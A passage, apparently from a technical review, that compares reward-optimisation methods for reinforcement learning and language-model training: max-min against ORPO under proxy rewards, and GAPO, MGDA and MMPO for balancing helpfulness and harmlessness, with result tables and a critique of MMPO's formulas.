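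Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, which trains on the proxy and penalises χ. In the RLHF task, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The other tasks were simulations. "Gain" in the table is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, in each task's own units.

| Task | Gain, ORPO | Gain, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
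|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 338 | 254 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −0.83 | 1.00 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 30,000 | 31,500 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 3.14 | 2.28 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 0.54 | 0.35 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min has a better worst case than ORPO in every task, but its gain in true reward is 25% to 35% smaller for traffic, tomato watering and RLHF. This comparison favours ORPO, because ORPO's settings were chosen using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. In the pandemic task, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, but max-min didn't. A version of ORPO with a better estimate of χ gained 0.95, almost as much as max-min, so the estimate probably accounts for most of max-min's improvement over ORPO in that task.

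All five max-min policies have worst cases below 0. These are better than ORPO's but worse than the reference policy's, so not training at all would have given a better worst case. The reference policy's worst case is exactly 0, because a and χ are both zero, so an agent that fully solved the max-min problem would never score below 0.

A more restricted adversary gave better results. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights, as in Syed and Schapire's work. The worst cases within this smaller set were 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, both better than the reference policy. The gain in true reward was 329 in traffic, close to ORPO's, and 2.11 in the pandemic task, the highest of any method. But the guarantee depends on having the right features. When the adversary could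 also use the true reward's features, some of which were missing during training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic task.

Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble of reward models in the RLHF task. It reached the highest proxy reward of the methods they trained, but improved the true reward by only 0.15. Combining proxies, including by taking the minimum over K reward models, helps little if they make the same mistakes.

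### Balancing rewards without a minimum

Most language-model training with several rewards still uses a weighted sum, and many recent methods are designed to stop one reward from dominating the sum. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which combines the objectives' gradients g_k using non-negative weights α_k that sum to one, chosen to make the combined gradient Σ_k α_k g_k as short as possible. A small step in that direction improves every objective, and by the same amount for those with positive weights. This differs from max-min, which depends on the levels the objectives have reached rather than on how much each improves.

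In the two-action example, raising p always helps the first objective and hurts the second, so the gradients point in opposite directions, and the weights (0.2, 0.8) cancel them. MGDA therefore stays wherever it starts. From p = 0.5 it stays at (2, 0.5), and from p = 0.9 it stays at (3.6, 0.1). Both are Pareto optimal, and MGDA has no criterion for choosing between them.

Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by a power of its length. This makes each step improve objectives with larger gradients more, since they usually have more room to improve. They trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness on two datasets.

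| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful / harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 / 1.78 | 5.75 / 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 / −11.77 | 9.44 / −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 / 13.05 | −2.53 / 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 / 1.83 | 7.62 / 5.70 |
| MGDA | 7.34 / 5.94 | 10.90 / 8.22 |
| GAPO | 7.48 / 7.92 | 12.56 / 9.82 |

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. On both datasets, the lower of a model's two scores is highest for GAPO, even though GAPO doesn't maximise the minimum, so it is a strong baseline for a max-min method. On HH-RLHF, GAPO is also more helpful than the model trained for helpfulness alone, which suggests that the single-objective run was far from optimal.

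Other methods change how the rewards enter the sum. In GRPO, a common algorithm, developers typically combine the rewards' advantages with fixed weights. GDPO first normalises each reward separately, so that a reward with a large scale doesn't dominate the others. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a priority order among the objectives. Its method, MMPO, is meant to remove the part of each lower-priority gradient that conflicts with a higher-priority one, then limit how much any objective can change the model.

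The first step has no effect in the formulas Mao and colleagues give. They build perpendicular directions from the objectives' gradients, express the weighted sum in those directions and add the pieces back together, which returns the original weighted sum. Any difference from ordinary training must therefore come from the limits, from their changes to the reward data or from code details that the formulas omit.

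A test of MMPO used an 8-billion-parameter model that picks out and explains technical terms on shopping pages. The model trained with MMPO had a completeness score of 94.11%, which was 6.48% higher than with GDPO and 10.53% higher than with GRPO. It covered 22.82% of the text, closer to the target of about 22% than the 24.54% with GDPO or 23.75% with GRPO. Raw coverage doesn't suit an average or minimum of scores, because more coverage is better only up to a point. Developers must first convert it into a reward that falls as coverage moves away from the target in either direction.
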